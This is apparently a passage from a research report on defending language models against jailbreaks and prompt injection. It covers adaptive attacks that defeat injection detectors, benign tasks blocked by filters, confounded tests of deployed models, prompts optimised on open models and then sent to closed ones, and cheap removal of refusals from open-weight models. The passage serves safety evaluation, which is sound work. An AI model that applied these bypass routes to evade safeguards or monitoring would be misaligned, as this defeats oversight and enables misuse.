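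Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could do this to four prompt-injection detectors, with success rates of 71% to 94% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main model. The attacker could see the detector's verdict and confidence score, which commercial services normally hide. Most of the detectors were also small classifiers, so the result does not show that larger ones would fail as often.

Filters can also block legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a detector, 72% with PromptGuard and 39% with PIGuard, the hardest detector to defeat. The attack success rate for a layered system should therefore be reported with the share of harmless requests it blocks, just as over-refusal matters for a trained model.

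### What tests of deployed systems leave open

The reports from deployed systems are poor evidence of how well refusal training works on its own, because testers usually attack the model and its other safeguards together. An attack might fail because the model refused, but also because a classifier blocked the request or the operator suspended the account.

In Huang and colleagues' tests of o1-mini, an external filter blocked 1,023 of the 2,500 attempts. Without the filter, the model might have refused all or none of these, so the success rate against its refusals alone could have been between 22% and 62%. Developers could measure this rate by repeating the same attacks with the filter off, and then publish both results.

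Outsiders can rarely run gradient attacks on closed models because they lack the weights. A deployed model might be highly vulnerable to a refusal penalty on its own hidden states, and outside testers would be unable to discover this directly. Transfer attacks are a partial substitute, but their failure may mean only that the open and closed models differ. The Institute's tests are also limited because the hours of expert effort depend on who the experts are and what they already know, so seven hours on one system and six on another do not rank the two precisely.

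### Whether layered protection is enough

Layered defences can be useful even if every layer can be broken. If a jailbreak takes an expert many hours, most people who want to misuse a model will give up or make enough attempts for the operator to notice. The operator can then ban their accounts and fix the weakness. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

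Critics can point out that determined attackers matter most for the gravest harms, and that the Institute's team has broken every system it tested. Attackers can also avoid much of the monitoring by searching for a prompt on an open model and sending only the finished version to the closed one, as IRIS did. Timm and colleagues add that someone stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model, so strong protection on two models does little if a similarly capable third costs $58 to break.

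Layered defences offer even less protection for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers, and the developer cannot monitor use or repair a weakness in copies already downloaded. The Institute reports that simple techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from such models. It sees some early promise in removing harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous capability, but considers it unclear how precisely this can work. An open model's protection has to be in its weights, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that current immunisation methods cannot reliably keep it there.
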